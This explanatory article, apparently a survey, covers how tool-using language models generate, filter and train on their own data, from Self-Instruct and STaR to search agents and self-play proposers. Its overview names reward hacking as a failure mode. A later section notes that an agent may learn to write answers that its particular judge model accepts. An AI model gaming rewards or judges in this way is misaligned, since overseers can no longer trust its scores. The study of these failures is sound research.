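# Self-generated training data for tool-using language models: how it is made without human annotation, and how errors spread and reinforce themselves

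## What does it mean for a tool-using model to write its own training data?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats until it has produced an answer or a piece of code. Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of existing text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. People used to make most of those examples by hand. With self-generated training data, the model attempts tasks, some procedure picks out the attempts that look good, and the next version of the model trains on those.

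The approach is most appealing when examples are expensive to write, and examples of tool use are among the most expensive. To show a model how to research a question, a person has to write down every search, its results, and the reasoning between steps.

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading what they return, until it finishes a task. The usual pattern comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes this pattern as the dominant way to prompt an agent. The model writes a thought, which is free text with no effect on the outside world. It then writes an action, a short command that a surrounding program recognises and carries out. The program appends the result, called the observation, to the text, and the model reads it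 before writing its next thought.

Yao and colleagues gave their model three actions on Wikipedia. *Search* returns the first five sentences of the page on a named subject, or five similar titles if there is no such page. *Lookup* returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string. *Finish* submits an answer. Suppose the question is which river flows through the city where Marie Curie was born. The model might start with the thought that it has to find the birthplace first, then call search[Marie Curie]. If the opening sentences mention Curie's prizes but not her birthplace, the model calls lookup[born] and gets a sentence that names Warsaw. It then calls search[Warsaw], reads that the city is on the Vistula, and submits the answer with finish[Vistula]. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it requires facts from two or more documents. The full record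 of the attempt, with its thoughts, tool calls, tool results and final answer, is a trace (many papers say "trajectory" or "rollout").

None of this strictly needs training. Yao and colleagues put six hand-written traces in the prompt of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and it followed the pattern. Smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did less well, and with prompting alone ReAct was the worst of the four methods compared. The large model then generated traces for fine-tuning the smaller ones, so nobody had to write them by hand. After fine-tuning on just 3,000 of these traces, all ending in correct answers, ReAct was the best of the four methods.

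### Learning from examples and learning from reward

Supervised fine-tuning is training by imitation. The developer assembles a dataset $D$ of inputs $x$ and desired outputs $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. Minimising this makes the examples in $D$ more probable. The formula has no term for whether an example is true, so a fluent trace with a wrong answer pulls on the parameters exactly as hard as a good one.

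In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a reward function scores each one, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Online reinforcement learning draws fresh attempts from the updated model throughout training, while offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed batch. In their survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trace a move from prompting (2022–2023) to supervised fine-tuning (2023–2024) to reinforcement learning (2024 onwards), and expect working systems to combine all three. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning overlap. If a developer has a model make many attempts, discards the failures and fine-tunes it on the rest, that is already a crude form of reinforcement learning.

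### Four jobs that people used to do

Making training data for a tool-using model involves writing tasks, demonstrating solutions, judging the results, and choosing which examples to train on. A model can take over each of these steps.

To get tasks, a developer shows the model a few sample tasks, or a document, and prompts it for a new one. A model in this role is the proposer, and the model that attempts the task is the solver; often they start as copies of the same model. Demonstrations then require only computation, since the solver can attempt each task as many times as the developer likes. A program can check the final answer against a reference answer that came with the task, or a language model prompted to act as a judge can score the trace. A filter, which may be a fixed rule or another model, chooses what to train on. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and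 colleagues, 2023) used the model itself as the filter. The model wrote instructions to match existing web documents, then selected the best of its own candidates for training, a step the paper calls self-curation. One full pass of generating, filtering and training is a round.

A model can gain from training on its own output because only selected attempts are kept. Suppose a model answers a certain type of question correctly in three attempts out of ten. Fine-tuning on all ten would mostly reproduce the same mixture of right and wrong answers, while fine-tuning on only the three correct ones makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in those attempts. The filter supplies the new information, so it is important to track its precision, which is the share of kept traces that are correct.

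### Where the methods came from

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write new tasks. They and their labmates started the pool with 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked instance. At every step, the program showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and prompted it to add more. GPT-3 then produced an input and an output for each new instruction. A new instruction entered the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap, was below 0.7 against every existing instruction. Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, instructions of implausible length, and instances that gave different outputs for the same input. The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

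These rules catch duplicates and malformed text, but they don't test whether an answer is right. One of the researchers therefore checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three were valid in 54%, so nearly half of the sampled examples that passed the filter had at least one flaw.

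Training on these examples still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an OpenAI model trained on human annotation. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because even the faulty examples mostly had the right form or were partly correct. That fits GPT-3's behavior before fine-tuning, when it tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop. A model can learn to answer the question it is asked even when many of its examples are faulty, but it would be rash to expect the same tolerance for errors when it is learning to get facts right.

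Some months earlier, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had used demonstrations written by the model but kept the human answers. The researchers started with a dataset of questions with known answers and about ten examples of written-out reasoning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question, and a program kept the reasoning wherever the answer matched the known one. The researchers fine-tuned on this reasoning and repeated the process, starting each round of training from the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting. Questions the model kept failing gave it nothing to learn from, so the researchers revealed the answer, had the model write reasoning that led to that answer, and trained on the reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt.

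On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a 6-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% this way. The same model reached 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues also wrote down the link to reinforcement learning. If an attempt earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the direction in which training should move the parameters is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p_M(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right],$$

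where $\hat r_i$ is the reasoning the model $M$ produced for question $x_i$, $\hat y_i$ its answer, and $y_i$ the known one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is zero for a wrong answer, so failed attempts drop out of the sum, just as they drop out of the filtered dataset.

The same formula checks the answer $\hat y_i$ but not the reasoning $\hat r_i$, so bad reasoning can enter the training data. With five options per question, random guessing is right a fifth of the time, and the model is then trained on whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Zelikman and colleagues found correct answers whose reasoning merely asserted that the chosen option had the property in question. When they tried to get more data by sampling more randomly, correct answers with faulty reasoning became more common and the trained models got worse. Tools reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Yao and colleagues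 read 50 ReAct traces that had ended in correct answers and found invented facts or faulty reasoning in 6% of them, compared with 14% for reasoning without tools.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, replaced the known answer with a score and tested the method on machine translation. In the Grow step, the model writes many translations of each source sentence. In the Improve step, a reward model scores them, and the model is fine-tuned only on those above a threshold $\tau$. Sampling takes the most compute, so each Grow step is followed by several Improve steps. The threshold rises with each Improve step (for example, 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9), which leaves a smaller set with higher scores. On German-to-English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 with ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1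 after two.

Human raters preferred ReST's translations to the supervised model's, but their scores were highest after one Grow step, even though the reward kept rising with more steps. Gulcehre and colleagues attributed this gap to the reward model, which had learned from human preferences and became less reliable as the translations grew less like those it had seen.

With Toolformer the idea reached tools. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, used neither known answers nor a reward model. Their test was whether a tool's result made the text that followed easier to predict. They took ordinary web pages and, with a handful of hand-written examples for each tool, prompted a 6.7-billion-parameter model to insert calls to a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a question-answering system or a Wikipedia search wherever these might help. A program executed the calls. For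 a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with a call $c_i$ at position $i$ and a result $r_i$, they measured how badly the model predicts the rest of the text when it has first read some prefix $\mathbf{z}$:

$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\, \log p_M(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1}).$$

The weights $w$ shrink to zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the words right after it. Schick and colleagues then compared two losses. The first, $L_i^+$, is the loss when the prefix holds both the call and its result. The second, $L_i^-$, is the lower of two values: the loss with no call at all, and the loss with the call but no result. A call stayed in the data only if

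$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f .$$

Using the lower value prevents a call from being counted as useful merely because its own wording makes the following text easier to predict. The remaining calls were put back into the web pages, and the model was trained on those pages.

The scores of individual calls show that the criterion is useful but fallible. In a sentence about the length of the Nile, a question that returned "6,853 km" scored 2.08. In a medical text that mentioned "85 patients (23%)", a calculator call that divided 85 by 23 scored −0.02 and was rejected. But on a web page promising a "fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned a passage about a 1971 pop single, and this useless call scored 0.92. It passes a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 1.0 removes it, but also cuts the number of Wikipedia search examples by about 70%, from 207,241 to 60,974. Schick and colleagues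 thought a little of this noise might help by discouraging the model from blindly following whatever a tool returns.

The gains were large for the time. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 40.4%, while GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. But the model could not learn to use one tool's output as another tool's input, because each call in the training data was generated independently and the data therefore contained no chains of calls. Producing a trace like the one about Marie Curie requires a different way of generating data.

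### What people still supply

Descriptions such as "without human annotation" are accurate only in the narrow sense that people supplied no labels, answers, demonstrations or ratings for training. People may still have done a good deal of other work, and some systems with "self" in their description do not meet even this narrow definition. STaR needed known answers. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which applied a simplified ReST to mathematics and programming, lists as limitations that people must collect a set of problems for each new task and must design or train a reward function. *Re-ReST* (2024), a self-training method for agents, assumes that feedback based on the true answer is available.

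More recent systems need less human input, but they still need some. In *SELF-GUIDE*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) set out to train a model for a given task with no external training signal, but they supplied an instruction, up to three examples, a hand-made list of phrases that disqualify an output, and a rule that output lengths must fall within two standard deviations of the examples' average. They also tuned the settings on other, labeled tasks. The search agent in *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) trains on no human-written questions or answers, but people chose its Wikipedia collection, search engine, prompts, reward formula, and mix of easy and hard questions.

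These inputs are few, but each affects much of the training data. Unlike an annotator's mistake in labeling one example, a badly written filter rule affects every trace in every round.

### One's own output and a stronger model's

Much synthetic data is distilled rather than self-generated, meaning that a stronger "teacher" model produces the examples and a weaker "student" trains on them. A 540-billion-parameter model wrote ReAct's 3,000 traces, for example, to train much smaller models. Alpaca, an early model that people often associate with Self-Instruct, also relied on distillation. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) explains that Alpaca's developers used the Self-Instruct procedure to generate the queries but took the outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. A single project can combine self-generation and distillation.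 In *ReST meets ReAct*, Aksitov (2023) used a search agent's traces both to improve the agent itself and to train a model about a hundred times smaller.

To measure what a teacher adds, Wang and colleagues kept their self-generated instructions and inputs, had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite the outputs, and fine-tuned GPT-3 again. The new model did 10% better in human evaluation than the one trained on GPT-3's own outputs.

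In distillation, a teacher model can correct a student's error if it doesn't make the same error itself. When a model trains on its own traces, only the tool results, the reference answers and the filter can correct its errors, and in the most automated systems the same model writes the reference answers and acts as judge. Successful distillation is therefore weak evidence that a model can improve alone, and claims about how self-generated data fails need separate evidence.

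Training on self-generated data can go wrong in three ways. First, wrong traces can pass the filter, and repeated rounds of training can then make the same mistakes more common. Second, the data can become less varied, losing rare content first and quality later. This is called model collapse when it happens to models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. Third, models that propose or solve tasks can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure.

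## How does an agent turn its search traces into fine-tuning data?

Toolformer trained on isolated tool calls, but an agent that answers multi-hop questions has to learn from whole traces. A trace may contain ten or more decisions, some good and some bad, and the final answer is weak evidence of which were good. The developer therefore has to choose how to split traces into training examples and how to judge which examples are good.

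In December 2023 Aksitov and colleagues at Google addressed both problems by adapting ReST's cycle of Grow and Improve steps to a ReAct-style search agent. Later systems replaced many of the parts but still follow roughly the same order of steps.

### Five kinds of model call

A ReAct agent usually writes one continuous text. Aksitov's team instead divided the work into five kinds of call to the same language model, each with its own prompt:

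1. In a decision call, the model reads the question and the actions so far, then writes either a search query or a command to stop searching.
2. In a summary call, it reads the snippets that the search engine returned, picks the relevant ones and summarises them, citing each by number.
3. In an answer call, it drafts a paragraph-length answer from what it has collected.
4. In a relevance check, it judges whether the draft addresses the question, and rewrites the draft if not.
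5. In a grounding check, it judges whether the snippets support the draft, and again rewrites it if not.

The decision and summary calls alternate until the model stops or has used up its ten searches, each of which typically returns three snippets.

The prompts look like Python code. The history of the trace, for instance, is a list named PAST_ACTIONS, and the model continues the program with its next action. Other software can easily read the output, but the format is hard for models to follow. Of the models the team tried, only PaLM 2-L, the largest of the three sizes in the study, could follow it consistently from a prompt, so it had to produce the first traces. The researchers wrote the prompts by hand, with 31 worked examples in total, five to nine for each kind of call. These are the only human demonstrations in the project.

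### Choosing among samples

Aksitov and colleagues took 500 training questions from each of four existing datasets. One was HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions. The other three came from Reddit forums where people ask for simple explanations or put questions to historians and scientists. The researchers used only the questions and not the answers, even for HotpotQA, where checking against them would have been easy. Many of the Reddit questions have no single correct answer.

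At every step the model writes several candidate outputs, four for the large model and sixteen for the smallest. The program keeps the one with the lowest perplexity and continues the trace from there. For a candidate $a$ of $T$ tokens, written in response to an input $c$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(a \mid c) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1}, c)\right).$$

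A low value means that the model assigned high probability to its own words. Outputs in the expected format tend to get low values, but a false statement in familiar phrasing can too.

Once the trace is complete, a second selection step picks the outputs used to train the next model. The judge, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L, is given the input to one step and ranks the candidate outputs. It is instructed to prefer relevant, grounded answers reached in few steps, to count any candidate with an empty field as bad, and not to assume that the agent knew anything beyond its input. The judge can catch a query that misses the point of the question or a summary that the snippets don't support, but it has nothing to check a false snippet against.

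The top-ranked candidate becomes the training target for that step, but the trace doesn't change. As a result, one training example may teach the model to search for one phrase, while later examples from the same trace include its original search for a different phrase.

The procedure also has no equivalent of ReST's score threshold. Aksitov's judge only compares candidates, so if all of them are poor, the best one still goes into the data. The procedure doesn't check the final answer either, so traces that end in a wrong answer also contribute examples.

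### One trace, eight training examples

Bamboogle, the test set for this agent, includes a question about the maximum airspeed, in km/h, of the third fastest bird. The agent named the golden eagle, at 320 km/h (200 mph), which matches the reference answer. Aksitov's team never trained on Bamboogle, but a similar training question would go through the following steps. The wording of the intermediate outputs is illustrative.

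| Row | Call | Past actions in the input | Output the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision | None | Search for "third fastest bird" |
| 2 | Summary | Search 1 | The golden eagle is third, according to link 2 |
| 3 | Decision | Search 1, summary 1 | Search for "golden eagle maximum airspeed" |
| 4 | Summary | Search 1, summary 1, search 2 | Its top speed is 200 mph, according to link 4 |
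| 5 | Decision | Both searches, both summaries | Stop searching |
| 6 | Answer | All of these and the stop command | The golden eagle, at 320 km/h |
| 7 | Relevance check | All of these and the draft answer | Pass |
| 8 | Grounding check | All of these and the draft answer | Pass |

Every row also contains the original question, and the summary rows contain the new snippets. A trace with $n$ searches has $n+1$ decisions, $n$ summaries and three closing calls, for a total of $2n+4$ rows. The first 2,000 traces produced 17,970 rows, or about nine each, so the average trace had roughly two and a half searches.

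Rows 1, 3 and 5 show why the input has to include the past actions. The three inputs have the same question and instructions and differ only in their history, but the correct outputs are a first search, a different search and a command to stop.

Mistakes also carry forward through the history. If the model had named the wrong bird in row 2, the later rows would include that bird in their input, and the model would learn from row 3 to look up that bird's speed, a sensible response to a false premise. Deleting row 2 would leave the error in the other six rows. Aksitov and colleagues suggest this as one reason why removing bad rows by hand did not help.

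But splitting also lets a failed trace yield good rows. If the agent identifies the bird correctly and then misreads its speed, the first three rows are sound. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents, using a critic model to mark each step as fit or unfit for training. In a manual analysis of 20 traces, mistakes made up at most 24% of the steps even when the agent had failed its task. Twenty traces is a very small sample, but if the figure is close to typical, discarding every failed trace throws away mostly good steps.

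Later search agents often skip the splitting. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSearch*, feed the whole trace to the model and compute the loss only on the tokens that the agent wrote:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, x)}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for the agent's thoughts, queries and answer, and 0 for search results. Without this mask, the model would also practise writing search results, a bad habit in an agent that ought to wait for real ones. Training on a whole trace also avoids repeating the history in row after row. Separate rows, on the other hand, let the developer drop irrelevant snippets from the history and replace a single target.

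### What two rounds achieved

For the first round, Aksitov and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-L on its own 2,000 traces. The resulting model then attempted each of the same questions four times, producing 8,000 traces for the second round. They also fine-tuned two smaller models, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-XS, on the data from each round. An earlier pilot used 500 traces, about 30% of which people removed as bad.

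The table gives the percentage of Bamboogle's 125 questions answered correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Training data | Smallest model (XS) | Small model (S) | Large model (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompts only | – | – | 70.3 |
| Pilot traces | 44.7 | 56.6 | 71.5 |
| First round | 54.4 | 61.9 | 74.0 |
| Second round | 65.9 | 69.7 | 76.1 |

Only the last column shows self-improvement. The small models wrote none of the traces in the training data, so their gains are distillation from the large model. The jump from 44.7% to 65.9% reflects several changes at once, since the pilot had far fewer traces, fewer kinds of question and no ranking by a judge. The better teacher mattered more than the extra data. With the data held at one trace per question, the smallest model scored 54.4% when trained on first-round traces and 63.4% when trained on second-round ones. A second trace per question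 raised this to 65.6%, and going to four added almost nothing.

The scores themselves came from a language model, PaLM 2-L again, which compared each answer with Bamboogle's reference answer. Aksitov's team checked this judge against human ratings of a range of agents and found a correlation of 0.98. They also had people grade one run of each final model:

| Test set | Large, prompts only | Smallest, second round | Small, second round | Large, second round |
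|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle (125 questions) | 68.8 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
| BamTwoogle (100 questions) | 68.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 |

BamTwoogle is the better test because the researchers wrote it separately and kept it for the final measurement. They had already used Bamboogle to choose the sampling temperature and the training checkpoints, and to decide whether another round was worthwhile. Both small models nearly equal the prompted large model on Bamboogle but score five points below it on BamTwoogle. The large model improves on both sets, though only by seven correct answers on one and six on the other. These gains each come from a single run, which is weak evidence. But the ten automatic runs also show a gain, so it is reasonable to accept that the large model improved modestly.

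The two self-checks account for very little of this improvement. They added 0.8 points before any training and 1.1 points after the second round, so the agent got better at searching and answering without getting much better at catching its own errors.

### Other signs of a good trace

In 2024, several groups tried stronger signals than a judge's ranking. Researchers also applied the method to agents that operate websites, as in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024).

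*AutoAct* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) filtered traces by their final answer. People supplied a task description, a library of tools and a few question-answer pairs. The model wrote more pairs in the style of Self-Instruct, then attempted the questions with tools. *AutoAct* kept only the traces whose answer exactly matched the one the model had written for that question. It then divided these traces by function and used them to train three copies of the model, one to plan, one to fill in the details of tool calls and one to review the result.

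On HotpotQA, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 48.47 after training on filtered traces, compared with 32.84 with prompting alone. Training on unfiltered traces did not help, with a score of 32.51. The filter's success is a little surprising, since a match shows only that the model's own answers agreed. Gains levelled off at about 200 traces. Qiao and colleagues suspected that the model had little more knowledge to draw on when writing questions, and that new questions mostly resembled earlier ones.

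An agent that only imitates its own successes may never try anything new. To avoid this, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ReAct Meets ActRe*, replaced about half of the agent's actions with random ones. They prompted GPT-3.5 separately to invent a reason for each random action, and the program put that reason before the action, as though the agent had thought of it first. STaR similarly had a model write reasoning for answers it had already been shown. The simulated environment's built-in reward then identified the successful traces. In training, successes counted as +1 and the agent's own failures as −1, which makes the failures less likely.

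In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a 7-billion-parameter model completed 86% of 134 unseen tasks after learning from GPT-3.5's traces. Over the next three rounds it completed 94%, 96% and 95%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, success rose from 45.4% to 49.0% in one round and then levelled off. Training on successes alone reached only 45.6% in that round, so including the failures helped. But GPT-3.5 wrote both the initial traces and the invented reasons, so the improvement is partly distillation.

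Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, moved the comparison down to single actions. At each web page the model proposes several actions, and a frozen copy of the original model ranks them by how useful they look. A tree search follows various branches to the end and records how often each action led to success. The value of action $a$ after history $h$ combines the two:

$$Q(h,a) = \alpha\,\tilde{Q}(h,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}(h,a),$$

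where $\tilde{Q}$ is the average success found by the search, $\hat{Q}$ comes from the ranking, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. When two actions on the same page differ enough in value, they form a preference pair.

Such pairs call for a different kind of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes an input $x$, a preferred output $y_p$ and a rejected output $y_d$, and minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_p \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_p \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_d \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

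Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference version of the model, usually the one before this training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A smaller $\beta$ lets the new model move further from the reference. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which trains only on outputs to imitate, this loss also uses examples of outputs to avoid.

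Putta and colleagues tested the method on OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site. Llama-3-70B completed 18.6% of bookings without training and 67.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on 600 successful traces. Further preference training on whole traces raised this to 71.8%, while the full method, which uses pairs of actions, reached 81.7%. About three quarters of the gain from training therefore came from the simplest step, imitating successes. Letting the trained agent run a tree search during the test raised its success rate to 95.4%. The researchers generated the booking requests with a program and used GPT-4-V, a stronger model that can read screenshots, to judge whether each booking had succeeded, based on four criteria they wrote.

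### When a correct answer is not enough

A trace can end in a correct answer even if its tool call contributed nothing. Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct written descriptions of a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator, but no examples of their use. The model attempted questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the researchers filtered its traces using the datasets' answers.

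Training only on correct traces that included a tool call made the model call tools much more often. On TriviaQA's validation questions, the share of attempts with a call rose from 14.5% to 67.0%, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.9%. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. The filter had selected traces in which the model used a tool and was right, including many for questions it could have answered unaided. Toolformer's stricter test, based on whether the tool's result helped, would have removed some of these calls.

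Training on every correct trace, with or without a tool call, worked better. Luo and colleagues also tried DPO on pairs that do isolate the tool's contribution, taken from questions the model answered correctly with tools and incorrectly without them. They report accuracy, in per cent, on test sets that include two datasets kept out of training. NQ-Open has questions that people typed into Google, and PopQA has questions about obscure subjects.

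| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without tools | 77.5 | 63.2 | 41.1 | 31.6 |
| Prompt with tools | 75.0 | 58.4 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| Fine-tuning on all correct traces | 78.9 | 61.3 | 40.6 | 35.3 |
| Preference training | 73.9 | 57.1 | 37.8 | 33.5 |

The fine-tuned model's main success was on PopQA, where it scored 3.7 points higher than the original model without tools. Offering the tools accounts for 1.5 of those points, and self-training for the other 2.2. On GSM8K and NQ-Open, the fine-tuned model still did worse than the original model without tools. It improved on TriviaQA, but probably not because of better tool use, since it used tools on only 7.3% of questions, half as often as before.

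The disappointing result for preference training may come from how Luo and colleagues built the pairs. When a pair covered the whole conversation, the loss included the tools' output, which the agent does not write. When a pair covered a single response, the model got no practice answering from tool output. They ran only one round, so they could not tell whether a second would have helped. They needed no demonstrations, but they did need human questions and answers.

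### Alternating with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning generates traces as a by-product, since the model makes many attempts at each question. Zhang and colleagues use the best of these attempts for fine-tuning before the next stage of reinforcement learning. They start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and split 80,000 questions with known answers, taken from four existing datasets, into ten parts. The model makes 16 attempts at each question in a part. An attempt earns 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.5 for a wrong answer in that format, and 0 if the format is wrong. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above average and lowers that of the rest.

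The program selects traces for fine-tuning in three steps. It first keeps those with a reward of at least 0.7, which in practice means a correct answer. If a question has several correct traces, it keeps only the one with the most tool calls. It then adds the traces from earlier rounds and keeps the 2,000 with the most tool calls overall. As in STaR, each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model. The fine-tuned model is then the starting point for reinforcement learning on the next part of the data.

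Zhang and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning alone on the same questions. The table shows average percentage accuracy, first on the four datasets that supplied the training questions, then on three others.

| Iteration | Alternating, familiar datasets | Reinforcement learning only, familiar datasets | Alternating, new datasets | Reinforcement learning only, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
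| 1 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 51.5 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 53.6 | 52.7 |
| 3 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 53.7 | 53.2 |

Alternation makes no difference at first. It helps in the third iteration, when reinforcement learning alone gets worse on the familiar datasets, but even then its advantage on new datasets is only half a point.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct awarded the rewards during training and also marked the tests that produced these numbers, so the agent may have learned to write answers that this particular model accepts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the final score on the familiar datasets drops from 76.2% to 67.4%. The agent still beats DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent, under every judge tested. But only Qwen judged the comparison with reinforcement learning alone, which isolates the value of the self-generated traces.

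The preference for many tool calls is also debatable. Zhang and colleagues wanted traces with several steps of reasoning, and the agent did search more with each iteration, but the number of calls doesn't show whether a search was thorough or wasteful.

*UI-Voyager* (2026), which trains an agent to operate graphical interfaces, still uses the basic loop, in which each round's model produces the traces for the next and only successful traces are kept. For search agents, *Iris* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It takes questions that the current agent answers correctly in at most half of its attempts, and from the successes it chooses the shortest trace that still has a minimum number of tool calls. The minimum is meant to exclude lucky guesses, and the preference for short traces discourages needless searching. As the agent improves, easy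 questions drop out of the pool automatically.

The first traces come from a stronger teacher. A judge reads them turn by turn and can exclude up to 10% of a trace's turns from the loss, such as redundant searches or calls to nonexistent tools. The agent therefore doesn't learn to produce these mistakes, but they remain in the context, so it still learns from the turns that follow them. Past actions required much the same compromise in Aksitov's early search agent.

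The larger of the two *Iris* agents, with 397 billion parameters, scores 88.6% on BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web, compared with 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Iris* agent's score falls to 72.6% without a program that clears the history and restarts the question when the text grows too long. Liu and colleagues give no scores for agents trained without the alternation, so it is impossible to tell how much the self-generated traces contributed beyond the teacher's. People contributed less here than in most of the earlier systems, because models also wrote many of the questions and their reference answers.

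## How can an agent also write the tasks it trains on?

Most of the agents described so far practised on questions that people had written. An agent learns less from a fixed set of questions as it improves. In *Search Self-play* (2025), Lu, Wen and colleagues trained a solver on questions from a proposer that they did not train. The solver was soon answering about nine in ten of these questions correctly, and its scores on two outside test sets rose at first, then began to fall.

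Having people write more questions would only postpone the problem, because each batch has to be harder than the last and still come with correct answers. The alternative is to train the proposer as well, so that its questions get harder as the solver improves.

### Why the best tasks are those the solver sometimes gets right

Most of the systems below train the solver with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, like the reinforcement learning in *EvolveSearch*, favours attempts that score above the average for their task. Attempt $i$ earns $r_i = 1$ if its answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. In the version that Lu and colleagues use, the attempt's margin over that average, called its advantage, is

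$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j .$$

If one of five attempts succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of 0.8 and each failure gets −0.2. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the task. For a pass rate of $p$, the average squared advantage is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p = 1/2$.

The pass rate can therefore be used to reward the proposer without a human judging difficulty. But a low pass rate can mean that a question is hard or that its reference answer is wrong, so designers also need a trustworthy source of reference answers. The systems differ most in what they use as that source.

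### Answers from code, votes and existing datasets

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets its reference answers by running code. One model both proposes and solves the tasks. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it must predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of input-output examples. In the last case, it gets only half of the examples, and its program must also reproduce the other half, so the program can't simply list the answers it was given.

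A task enters training only if its program runs without error, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and returns the same output when run twice. The loop started from a single program, which returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in code, from 40.2 to 50.4 across coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best competing model of that size, trained on 57,000 existing problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain came in mathematics, although every practice task was about code.

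A wrong reference answer is very unlikely in this scheme, because the program's output is used as the answer. However, the scheme only covers tasks that a program can check, which excludes most questions about the world.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the code with a vote. They trained two copies of one model, a proposer that writes maths problems and a solver that answers each of them ten times. The solver's most frequent answer becomes the reference answer. If $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that agree with it, the proposer's reward is

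$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| ,$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The proposer then writes 8,000 problems, and the solver trains only on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree.

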